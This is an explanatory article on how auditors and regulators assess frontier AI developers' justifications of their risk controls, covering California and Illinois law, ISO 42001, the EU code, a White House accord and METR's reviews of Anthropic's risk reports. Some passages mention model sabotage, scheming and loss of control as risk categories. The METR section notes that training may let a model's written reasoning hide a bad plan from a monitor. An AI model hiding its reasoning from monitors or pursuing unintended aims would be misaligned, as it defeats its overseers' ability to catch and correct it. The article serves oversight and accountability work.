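# How auditors judge an AI developer's own justification of its risk controls

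## Rules that let a firm choose its own controls

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, largely decide for themselves how to keep those systems from causing mass harm. One may train its model to refuse questions about pathogens and add a filter in case the refusals fail. Another may offer a risky model only to customers it has vetted. Each of these is a control, meaning any technical or organisational measure a developer uses to reduce a risk. Lawmakers in California and a few other places require the largest developers to have, publish and follow a plan for managing these risks, but mostly let them decide what it contains. An outsider who wants to know whether the controls are good enough therefore has to start from the developer's own argument that they are. Auditors, research groups and government institutes have begun to judge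 such arguments, using methods that come partly from aviation and other industries where the practice is much older.

### A rail or a result

*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) uses the example of a cliff to explain the choice facing a lawmaker. A prescriptive rule requires the landowner to put a rail one metre high along the edge, while a goal-setting rule requires the landowner to keep people from falling over, by whatever means. An inspector can check compliance with the prescriptive rule using a tape measure. Under the goal-setting rule, the landowner might instead move the footpath back fifty metres and plant gorse in between. The landowner must then explain why this is enough, and the inspector must judge that explanation, including whether gorse would stop children or people walking at night.

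*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives an AI example. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to harm themselves. A prescriptive rule could require the chatbot to reply with a crisis hotline. Alternatively, the law could require the developer to run a risk-management system that keeps scanning for problems, including ones no legislator has thought of. Coglianese and Crum think a regulator can do both, prescribing the hotline reply because that hazard is well understood and requiring the wider system for everything else.

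California considered mandating a specific control before it passed a law that lets developers choose their own. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down completely. Critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and its successor, SB 53, passed in 2025 without the shutdown requirement.

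### Why lawmakers leave the means open

Penny and colleagues drew their objections to prescriptive rules from two British inquiries, one into workplace safety and one into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. First, such rules shift responsibility for accidents to whoever wrote them. A landowner who installs a required rail has done everything the law asked, even if a child then climbs over it. Second, the rules are based on past experience, so they can fit a new design badly or even make it more dangerous. Third, they reflect the best practice at the time they were written, and may eventually stop a firm from adopting a better one.

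Coglianese and Crum add that AI regulators usually know less than developers, and that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for anyone to map its hazards in advance. They give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. A model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes that correlate with race, and a developer barred from using racial data will find this harder to detect. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call the underlying problem a "technical deficit": legislatures and regulators struggle to turn legal commands into technical requirements quickly enough.

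For the most capable models, the speed of change and the developers' better knowledge are stronger reasons to let firms choose their own controls than the variety of AI products is. Variety matters less when a law covers a few large developers and a short list of catastrophes.

Some evidence suggests that planning requirements can work. Coglianese and Crum cite research which found that toxic air pollution was lower in US states that required firms to plan for pollution prevention, and that foodborne illnesses fell after food producers had to write hazard plans. Officials can count illnesses and measure emissions, but nobody can yet run the same comparison on AI catastrophes, so these results support planning requirements in general more than their use in AI.

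### The reasoning behind SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of scholars for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), proposed a "trust but verify" approach that would use the industry's expertise and set up independent ways to check its safety claims. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) that his amendments to a later bill built on that approach.

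*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, sets out the reasoning most fully. It begins with the dilemma that lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may see serious harm come first. SB 53 is meant to resolve this by making developers produce evidence that later laws can use. The state trusts developers, who hold much of the technical knowledge, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies get powers to verify their claims. The lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report, so this is close to the designers' own account.

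*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text as listed in the policy database AGORA, applies its main duties to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

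Each of these developers must write, publish and comply with a framework, its own policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

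The measures in that list rely more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law gives the state no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the attorney general. This objection looks largely right from the law's text, which requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties but not to submit to an outside audit. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Among the states that have since passed similar laws, Illinois has made outside audits compulsory.

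### What the firm's freedom costs

The most obvious problem with these rules is that the firm writes its own safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a developer's argument about its own system. An engineer who has spent a year on a model has reasons to believe it is safe, and an employer with a launch date to meet may also want the engineer to believe this.

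Such rules also transfer policy discretion from the regulator to the firm, as Coglianese and Lazer (2001) wrote in *Management-Based Regulation*. Deciding how much risk of catastrophe to tolerate in exchange for a useful product is partly a question of values, and Hadfield and Clark see a "democratic deficit" when private firms answer such questions without public accountability. A firm also knows in advance what it may and may not do when rules are precise, according to a UK government study of goals-based and rules-based regulation. Under looser rules, the regulator and the firm may disagree about what counts as "good management", as Coglianese and Lazer note in a later version of their paper.

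Lawmakers leave the choice of controls to developers because developers know more, but an assessor who knows less then has to judge that choice. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, written about high-hazard industries, lists a lack of expertise to review firms' own plans among the main drawbacks of such rules. The problem is serious but perhaps not fatal, because an assessor can find a flaw in an argument without being able to design a better control, and can put the burden of proof on the developer. Penny and colleagues suggest that the regulator define in advance the bounds of an acceptable argument and its evidence, partly to deter firms from submitting arguments that have no chance of being accepted.

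Firms may also be bad at justifying the controls they choose. Penny and colleagues reported that some defence contractors struggled for years to produce reasonable arguments or convincing evidence. Safety specialists were scarce, and they often had to justify a system after others had finished designing it. The contractors were also used to documenting how much effort they had made, while the new standards required evidence of how the system behaved.

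### What a developer writes

A justification is a developer's written argument, with evidence, that the controls it chose for a specific system are enough. A framework sets out the developer's general policy, usually with thresholds, which are the levels of capability or risk at which the developer has said stronger controls are needed.

The most formal kind of justification is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In a risk report, which is less formal, a developer states how large it thinks a risk is and why, but does not always claim to meet a fixed standard. Anthropic has published risk reports on sabotage by its models.

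### Conformity and adequacy

A hypothetical developer commits in its framework to one afternoon of testing before each release. Testers ask the model forty virology exam questions, and the developer adds controls only if the model gets more than thirty-five right. The developer runs the test on every model and keeps perfect records, but no model has scored above thirty-five, so the developer has never added a control.

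An assessor who checks conformity, which is whether the developer did what its framework or the law requires, will find nothing wrong, because this developer followed its weak framework perfectly. An assessor who checks adequacy, which is whether what the developer did is enough to keep the risk acceptable, would want to know why exam questions stand in for practical laboratory help, why the threshold is thirty-five, and what a determined user could get out of the model in a month. A developer can also fail on conformity when its controls are adequate. For example, a developer that publishes a change to its framework ten days late has broken the law in California, probably without making anyone less safe.

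SB 53 mainly requires AI developers to write down how they will manage catastrophic risk and then do what they wrote. Its framework clause (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) mentions the "adequacy of mitigations", but only requires a developer to describe its approach to reviewing that adequacy. No clause sets how much catastrophic risk is too much, and the law does not order developers to prevent catastrophic harm.

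*The Frontier Act*, a federal bill from Rep. Trahan's office, would go further by having licensed outside bodies assess whether a developer's framework, governance and treatment of the risks it detects are adequate. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) said regulators might one day have to make such judgements, and recommended that they and others start practising early because the skills take time to develop.

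### Who does the assessing

An assessor is any outside person or body that judges a justification. "Auditor" is best kept for an assessor engaged, usually by the developer, to report against stated criteria. Assessors can also be non-profit evaluators, such as METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, or government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. An outside critic can also assess a published document without being commissioned. Barrett and colleagues came close to this. Their six reviewers worked mostly from what Google DeepMind had made public, though the company gave a little clarification at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft.

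Assessors also differ in how much testing they do themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmation from robustness work. In confirmation, the assessor examines how the developer reached its conclusions and whether they are well supported, while in robustness work the assessor tests the model's safety by other methods. Confirmation alone can miss a danger that the developer's tests could not detect.

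### The assessor's job in order

The order matters because an early failure can make later work pointless. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on their review, some of it reconstructing material that Google DeepMind had not published. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the safety case quickly and asked for the missing pieces first. A full assessment goes roughly as follows.

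1. Fix the question: which claim, about which system, in which setting, for how long and in support of what decision. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used its safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research.
2. Get the evidence, including test results, a description of the system and whatever confidential material the argument depends on.
3. Test the structure of the argument. The assessor looks for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the reasoning.
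4. Weigh the evidence and state how much confidence it supports. A poor score on a test may show only that the model did badly on that test.
5. Check that the controls work in practice, since a description of a filter does not show that it blocks anything.
6. Give a verdict, and make plain the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the controls and that someone must accept or refuse.
7. Follow up until the developer has fixed the problems, and reopen the assessment when the model or its use changes enough to undermine the original argument.

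## Deciding what the assessor must certify

An assessor's verdict depends on the question the client asks. The developer with the forty virology questions would pass an audit of conformity but probably fail one of adequacy. A customer who reads that the developer "passed an independent audit" cannot tell which question the assessor answered.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that when an assessment excludes major risks, customers may mistake a few favourable findings for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from strict entry requirements, but the warning applies to any assessor who agrees to a narrow scope.

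The terms of the job must also set what the assessor examines and how sure the assessor should be of the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines such auditing as verifying what developers claim and evaluating their practices against standards. It recommends examining the models a company uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, as well as its released models. It also describes four "AI Assurance Levels", with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. It proposes the lowest level as the baseline for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

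An outside assessor answers different questions under an Illinois statute, an international standard, a European code that companies may sign, and an accord between six companies and the White House.

| Arrangement | Who writes the criteria | What the outsider judges | Does the outsider judge adequacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislators list the topics and the developer supplies the content | Whether the developer substantially complied, and its internal controls | Only indirectly |
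| ISO/IEC 42001 | The standard sets the process and the firm sets its own risk criteria | Whether the firm's management system meets the standard | Only by the firm's own criteria |
| EU code of practice | The code sets the process and the developer sets its own acceptance criteria | Whether the developer has justified calling the risk acceptable | Yes, a public body can |
| White House accord | The companies | Whether the controls work | The accord leaves this open |

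### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The law uses the same revenue threshold, computing threshold and definition of catastrophic risk as California's, and its main addition is an audit requirement. Each large developer must hire a third party every year to perform "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

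The last two words limit the audit to section 10, which covers the framework, the reports on new models, the summaries of internal-use risks that go to the state, and the ban on misleading statements. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the Act's text is narrower. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor need not check them.

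The audit clause is the same as in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19. But legislators dropped two sentences from that draft about who counts as the developer when an outsider modifies a model, so an auditor may have to work out whose framework covers the modified version.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The Act defines neither "substantially" nor "material", so the auditor has to decide whether a missed test is material. One developer might skip a single test before a minor update, while another might skip its only biology test before releasing its most capable model.

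The report must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's "internal controls", including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act does not define that term either. Auditors normally use it for the procedures that make staff follow company policy, such as a sign-off before release. An auditor who reads the term this way could examine the sign-off thoroughly without testing the filter that blocks questions about pathogens.

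Adequacy can still enter the audit in two ways. First, the audit covers all of section 10, which includes the ban on misleading statements. Like California's ban, it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an auditor who finds a public claim that a risk is "very low" arguably has to ask whether the claim was reasonable. This is a weak test, since a reasonable claim can be wrong. Second, a developer's framework may commit it to release a model only when its controls keep the risk below a stated level. The auditor then cannot check compliance without checking whether the risk is below that level. A framework that promises only to "consider" the risk gives the auditor much less to check.

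The Act's rules on who may do the audit are fairly loose. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The Act does not mention auditors who helped design the controls under review, which is the conflict Desai worries about. However, the audit report must list conflicts of interest among the people involved. It must also name those people, describe the method and the information they reviewed, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

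The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may forbid note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

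State officials thus see roughly what the public sees. DLA Piper finds no provision that explicitly gives any state body a right to the unredacted report. Another clause exempts unredacted copies "in the possession of" officials from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to have one sometimes. They did not say how officials would get it. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer can be penalized for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework, but not for an unfavorable audit report alone. The attorney general would have to prove the violation behind the report, perhaps without the pages that describe it.

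### A firm's list of controls

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage the AI they develop or use. The organisation first sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then assesses its risks, chooses controls, and checks them against a reference list in the standard's annex for omissions. Next, it writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Management must approve the risk treatment plan and accept the residual risk.

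This is a small-scale version of a developer's justification of its risk controls. A firm might write that it excludes the controls on suppliers because it builds everything itself. An auditor from a certification body can then look for suppliers, and if there are any, the firm's reason fails. The auditor can also check whether a control that the risk assessment calls for is missing from the statement, or is listed there but not used in practice. Requiring a reason for each omission is useful because omissions are otherwise hard for an outsider to see.

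However, the auditor works from the firm's own assessment of its risks. The annex covers matters such as policies, data quality, impact assessments and event logs, but does not specify how strong a safeguard against weapons development should be. If a developer's risk assessment treats help with a pathogen as a minor problem, the developer may logically choose only a few controls. An auditor may challenge a careless assessment, but the standard sets no level of catastrophic risk at which to refuse a certificate. The certificate is evidence that the firm makes decisions about AI in an orderly way, but much weaker evidence that its decisions about mass harm are right.

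### Europe's model report

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to requiring a judgment on whether the risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to providers of the most capable models and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

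A signatory must define in advance how it will decide whether each of these risks is acceptable, normally with measurable tiers based on what a model can do. It must leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests and for controls that may weaken. Before it puts a model on the market, it must also write a model report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. In the report, it must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

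The second of these requirements helps an assessor after the model is released. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe because novices cannot carry out its laboratory instructions, and states that this argument holds only if no outside study finds otherwise. If such a study appears, the developer has already agreed that it matters.

The developer still sets its own tiers and writes the report. The code also generally expects independent outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions such as when the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The outside evaluators supply evidence, and the AI Office can question the conclusion. Of the four arrangements, only the code gives a public body both the full argument for accepting the risk and the standing to disagree with it. It is unclear whether the office has enough staff to review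 the argument for every major release.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior officers of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page text that calls for four layers of oversight at each company: controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

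"Whether the controls work" is a better question than whether the company complied with its own document, because a filter can match its description and still let attackers through. But the accord does not define "work". A filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests works in one sense, but an attacker can still beat it by trying forty times. Desai adds that the accord also does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

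On December 3, the companies agreed to a timetable. They will form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

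These dates put the auditor's appointment a month before the standards are due. An auditor engaged in December may have to agree a scope and a fee without knowing the criteria. The early appointment could help if the auditor helps to make the criteria testable, but it would then be judging against criteria it had helped to write. The White House statement also refers to hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean watching the model continuously, whereas the accord calls for an assessment of controls. A company and its auditor would benefit from agreeing in writing which of these services the company is buying.

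### Stating how much risk is acceptable

None of these arrangements specifies how much catastrophic risk is too much. A developer must therefore state an acceptance criterion, the condition a risk has to meet before the company will accept it. An assessor must then find out whether anyone could tell if a model failed to meet that criterion. Developers can state the criterion as a number, as a comparison or in words.

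A numerical criterion might require that the model have less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of materially contributing to an attack that kills more than 50 people. It has to specify the period, the harm and whether it applies to one model or to all the company's models together. Ten models that each just meet this limit together pose a risk of about one in 1,000 per year.

The number is hard to support. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten capable groups a year try to use the model for such an attack, that one in 100 gets past the controls, and that the model's help turns failure into success for one in 1,000 of those. The expected number of successful attacks is then 10 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0001 per year, or one every 10,000 years. If any of the three estimates is ten times too low, so is the result. Testers can directly measure only the second. To be 95% confident that fewer than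 one in 100 gets through, they would need about 300 independent attempts without a success, and the attempts would have to resemble those of real attackers. The arithmetic is still worth doing because the assessor can use it to see which estimate the argument depends on most.

A developer can avoid estimating a model's total risk by making a comparison instead. It might argue that the model is no more dangerous than one already on the market, or that it adds little to what people can find in a library. The Illinois Act uses a comparison of this kind in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot.

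That exclusion guards against a moving baseline, a common weakness of comparisons. If each release may be 10% riskier than the last, because 10% seems negligible, the risk can more than double in eight releases without any release failing the test. An assessor should ask for a comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the last model whose risk someone assessed from scratch.

Describing risk in words is the most flexible option and the hardest to check. Two readers can agree with a report that calls the risk of catastrophe "very low" even if one takes that to mean one in a million and the other one in 100. Words become usable when the developer ties them to things an assessor could observe. "Low" might mean that expert testers with a month of access found no reliable way past the controls. The developer must also say beforehand which word would stop a release. For catastrophes with no track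 record, a verbal scale that meets these conditions, plus a rough numerical range to expose disagreement, is probably more honest than a precise probability.

### When the developer changes its threshold

Anthropic's risk reports show why a fixed scale matters. The first, from February 2026, evaluated how far Anthropic's systems pose catastrophic risks in several categories, given their capabilities and the controls in place. According to a commentary on the second, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the risk became more severe in two of the four categories, though neither rose above "low".

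The risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. An assessor should ask whether the company had said in advance that "low" was acceptable. If the company decides this only after seeing the rating, it can accept the next increase in the same way.

Anthropic also revised its earlier rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. In this case the criterion stayed the same, but the earlier rating had relied on facts that turned out to be wrong. Anyone who had relied on that rating would need to revisit the decisions they based on it, including any release during those eleven months.

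The rating for the risk from AI that automates AI research stayed at "low", but according to the commentary, there was noticeably less conviction behind it because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated. A test is saturated when models score so near the top that it no longer separates a safe level of ability from a dangerous one. An assessor who compared only the ratings in the two reports would miss this change.

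A developer can also move the threshold. Suppose the company with the virology test builds a model that gets thirty-seven answers right, then raises its threshold from thirty-five to thirty-eight, explaining that exam questions are a poor guide to practical laboratory skill. The explanation may well be correct, but a company that wanted to avoid the cost of new controls would say the same thing.

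The assessor can partly separate these possibilities. The dates of internal drafts show whether anyone proposed the change before the score came in. If exam questions are a poor guide, the company should have replaced them with a better test instead of keeping them and raising the threshold. The assessor should also apply the old threshold to the new model and report both results, so that readers of the verdict know the model passed only because the threshold changed.

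Under the Illinois Act, a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The Act sets no test for the justification, so an auditor who checks only compliance could just confirm that the developer published it on time. Under the EU code, signatories should record how and why they changed a framework. This record helps an assessor reconstruct the history, but the code, like the Act, does not forbid a weaker threshold.

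Frameworks change often enough for this to be a practical problem. Anthropic (2026) replaced its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a third version on February 24, 2026. Its change log lists small edits on April 2 and a further version on April 29. The April 29 version lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, request outside review of risk reports. An auditor covering the first four months of that year would have had to work with four versions of the policy and match each decision to the version in force that day.

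A rule against loosening a framework would be simple, but might make matters worse. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that on balance it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adequate countermeasures, and notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Both the conclusion and the concerns seem right, and they favour letting developers change their thresholds, provided that someone outside the company sees the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

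### Judging without a national standard

The industry's sharpest objection to the Illinois audit concerned judgements of this kind. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that when a Senate committee first took up the bill in May 2026, the Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Amendments then specified who may audit, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Ninia Linero, representing the technology industry group TechNet, still objected to the committee that private actors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails.

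The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, described the audits as a way to ensure compliance. This answers part of the objection, because it is mostly a matter of fact whether a developer published its framework, ran the tests it promised and obtained the sign-offs it described. OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have to undergo the audits, testified in support of the bill.

The rest of the objection has some merit. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the established ones come from fields such as finance and do not cover how to judge a safeguard against bioweapons. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a developer's internal controls are good enough, with no rule to settle the matter. National standards may come, as the accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish some, but standards written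 by the companies under audit would themselves need outside scrutiny. DLA Piper also mentions a bipartisan federal discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license and oversee the auditing organisations.

The objection is weaker as an argument against having audits at all. Without an auditor, the developer makes the same subjective judgements alone, and has more at stake in the answer. A published report that names its authors and explains its method at least lets other people see the judgements and dispute them. Waiting for a standard could also take a long time, because auditors would have no cases to build one from.

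A developer can reduce the subjectivity by writing commitments that an outsider can test. Penalties for breaking commitments discourage this, because a promise to run twelve named tests is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate" testing. An auditor can remove some of the advantage of vagueness by reporting untestable commitments as ones nobody could check, rather than counting them as kept.

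## Getting access to the evidence

Even a commitment that an outsider could test is of little use to an assessor who cannot see the test. Suppose the developer with the forty virology questions publishes its latest score of thirty-one. An assessor cannot tell whether the model got nine questions wrong or refused to answer them, whether the testers used the version that customers now have, or whether they ran the exam five times and published the lowest score. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely gives exact test conditions or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

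### What each kind of claim needs

What an assessor should ask to see depends on the claim.

| Claim | What the assessor needs to see | What can otherwise stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | The model, including a version without refusals or filters, and full transcripts of the developer's tests | Half-hearted testing, broken tests, questions the model refused |
| A control works | A working copy to attack, and logs of what it blocked, what it let through and when it was off | Gaps in coverage, attacks that nobody tried |
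| Training did not have a certain harmful side effect | Training records, and the staff who ran the training | Anything that leaves no clear trace in how the finished model behaves |
| The developer followed its framework | Dated drafts, minutes and sign-offs, and the framework in force on the day | Reasons that someone supplied after the decision |

An inability claim is a claim that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Auditors need the most direct access to the model to check this kind of claim, because a model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it. When auditors check controls, the evidence they need most is logs. Someone who read only a description of Anthropic's classifier would have had no reason to suspect an eleven-month gap in it.

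Claims about training are the hardest to check from outside. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) asks how far training might have put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, a monitor that reads the reasoning may miss a bad plan. A tester who can only chat with the model has no good way to find out whether training had this effect. The review also asks how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

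METR listed its most important assumptions in an "assurance checklist" near the start and asked Anthropic to confirm them. A checklist like this takes little effort, and it gets the company to make explicit claims that could later prove wrong. But the assessor still has only the company's word. Documents that staff wrote before they knew an outsider would read them are usually better evidence than answers they wrote for the assessor. If the developer picks which transcripts to hand over, it can pick ones that reveal little, so the assessor should choose the dates or draw them at random.

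### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead writer is Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI, ranks audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Its AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from one to four.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of one system. The paper calls this the peak of current practice and proposes it as the baseline for any system no more than a year behind the best.

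An AAL-2 audit uses more non-public information than an AAL-1 audit, relies less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the whole company. An AAL-1 auditor might read the developer's account of how it decided to release a model. At AAL-2, the auditor might read the minutes and interview someone who argued against the release. The paper recommends that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon.

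At AAL-3, auditors take even less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, internal processes and risks. At AAL-4, they can rule out deception by the company on anything material. This would require knowing, for example, that the company had not run an undisclosed large training job. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and the paper recommends that the leading companies help to pilot them, starting with AAL-3.

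The paper lists several types of access, including model internals, training processes, records of how a company allocates its computing power, governance records and staff interviews. How much of each an auditor gets should depend on the audit's scope and the level of confidence the client wants.

An audit also takes longer at higher levels. An auditor can study one system in a single fixed-term engagement, but a company constantly changes its models and the software around them, so a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks. The paper therefore recommends deep periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. It also recommends that findings lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold.

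Only an AAL-4 audit can rule out material deception, and nobody can perform one today. A verdict at AAL-1 or AAL-2 therefore assumes that what the company showed the auditor was true and reasonably complete, and auditors should state this assumption in writing.

### The terms METR has worked under

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports several times since October 2025, on terms that differed a great deal.

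For the 2025 sabotage review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also shared sample data from earlier alignment tests and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. Its staff answered further questions in writing and on calls. METR published its checklist but could not publish the answers.

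Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the cuts Anthropic had made to the report. METR considered the scope of the cuts, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether the cuts struck a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether any affected a point on which METR disagreed with the report. The cuts were small and covered details of how Anthropic filters data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each cut where it occurred, so readers could be fairly sure that the rest of the text was intact.

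Some of the missing material mattered. Anthropic had cut its reasons for ruling out a dramatic jump in capability between an older model and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1. METR recommended replacing the missing passages with a summary. The final version stated that METR had seen an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" (the computation a model would have needed if training methods had stayed the same) and gave some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. Readers still could not check the estimate, but they knew that it existed and which claim relied on it.

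METR (2026) again received an unredacted report and other materials when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 the following March. According to METR, a later review, published in May, also drew on that material, including five passages missing from the public version and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

Terms were looser in a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve which non-public evidence was published, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, an aggregator's copy of METR's announcement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges compromises in this arrangement. The companies had a "silent exit option", apparently a right to drop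 out without METR announcing it. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It stood by its conclusions but wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

METR had access to much less evidence in October 2026. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the August 2026 report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept all its conclusions.

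A company's right to veto a review weakens even the reviews it lets through. If the company vetoes a harsh review, readers won't know that review existed, so the ones they see may be the kinder ones. An assessor who knows about the veto may also soften a sentence so that the company doesn't block the whole review. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed the veto, so readers can take it into account, but outsiders can't tell how much to adjust for it.

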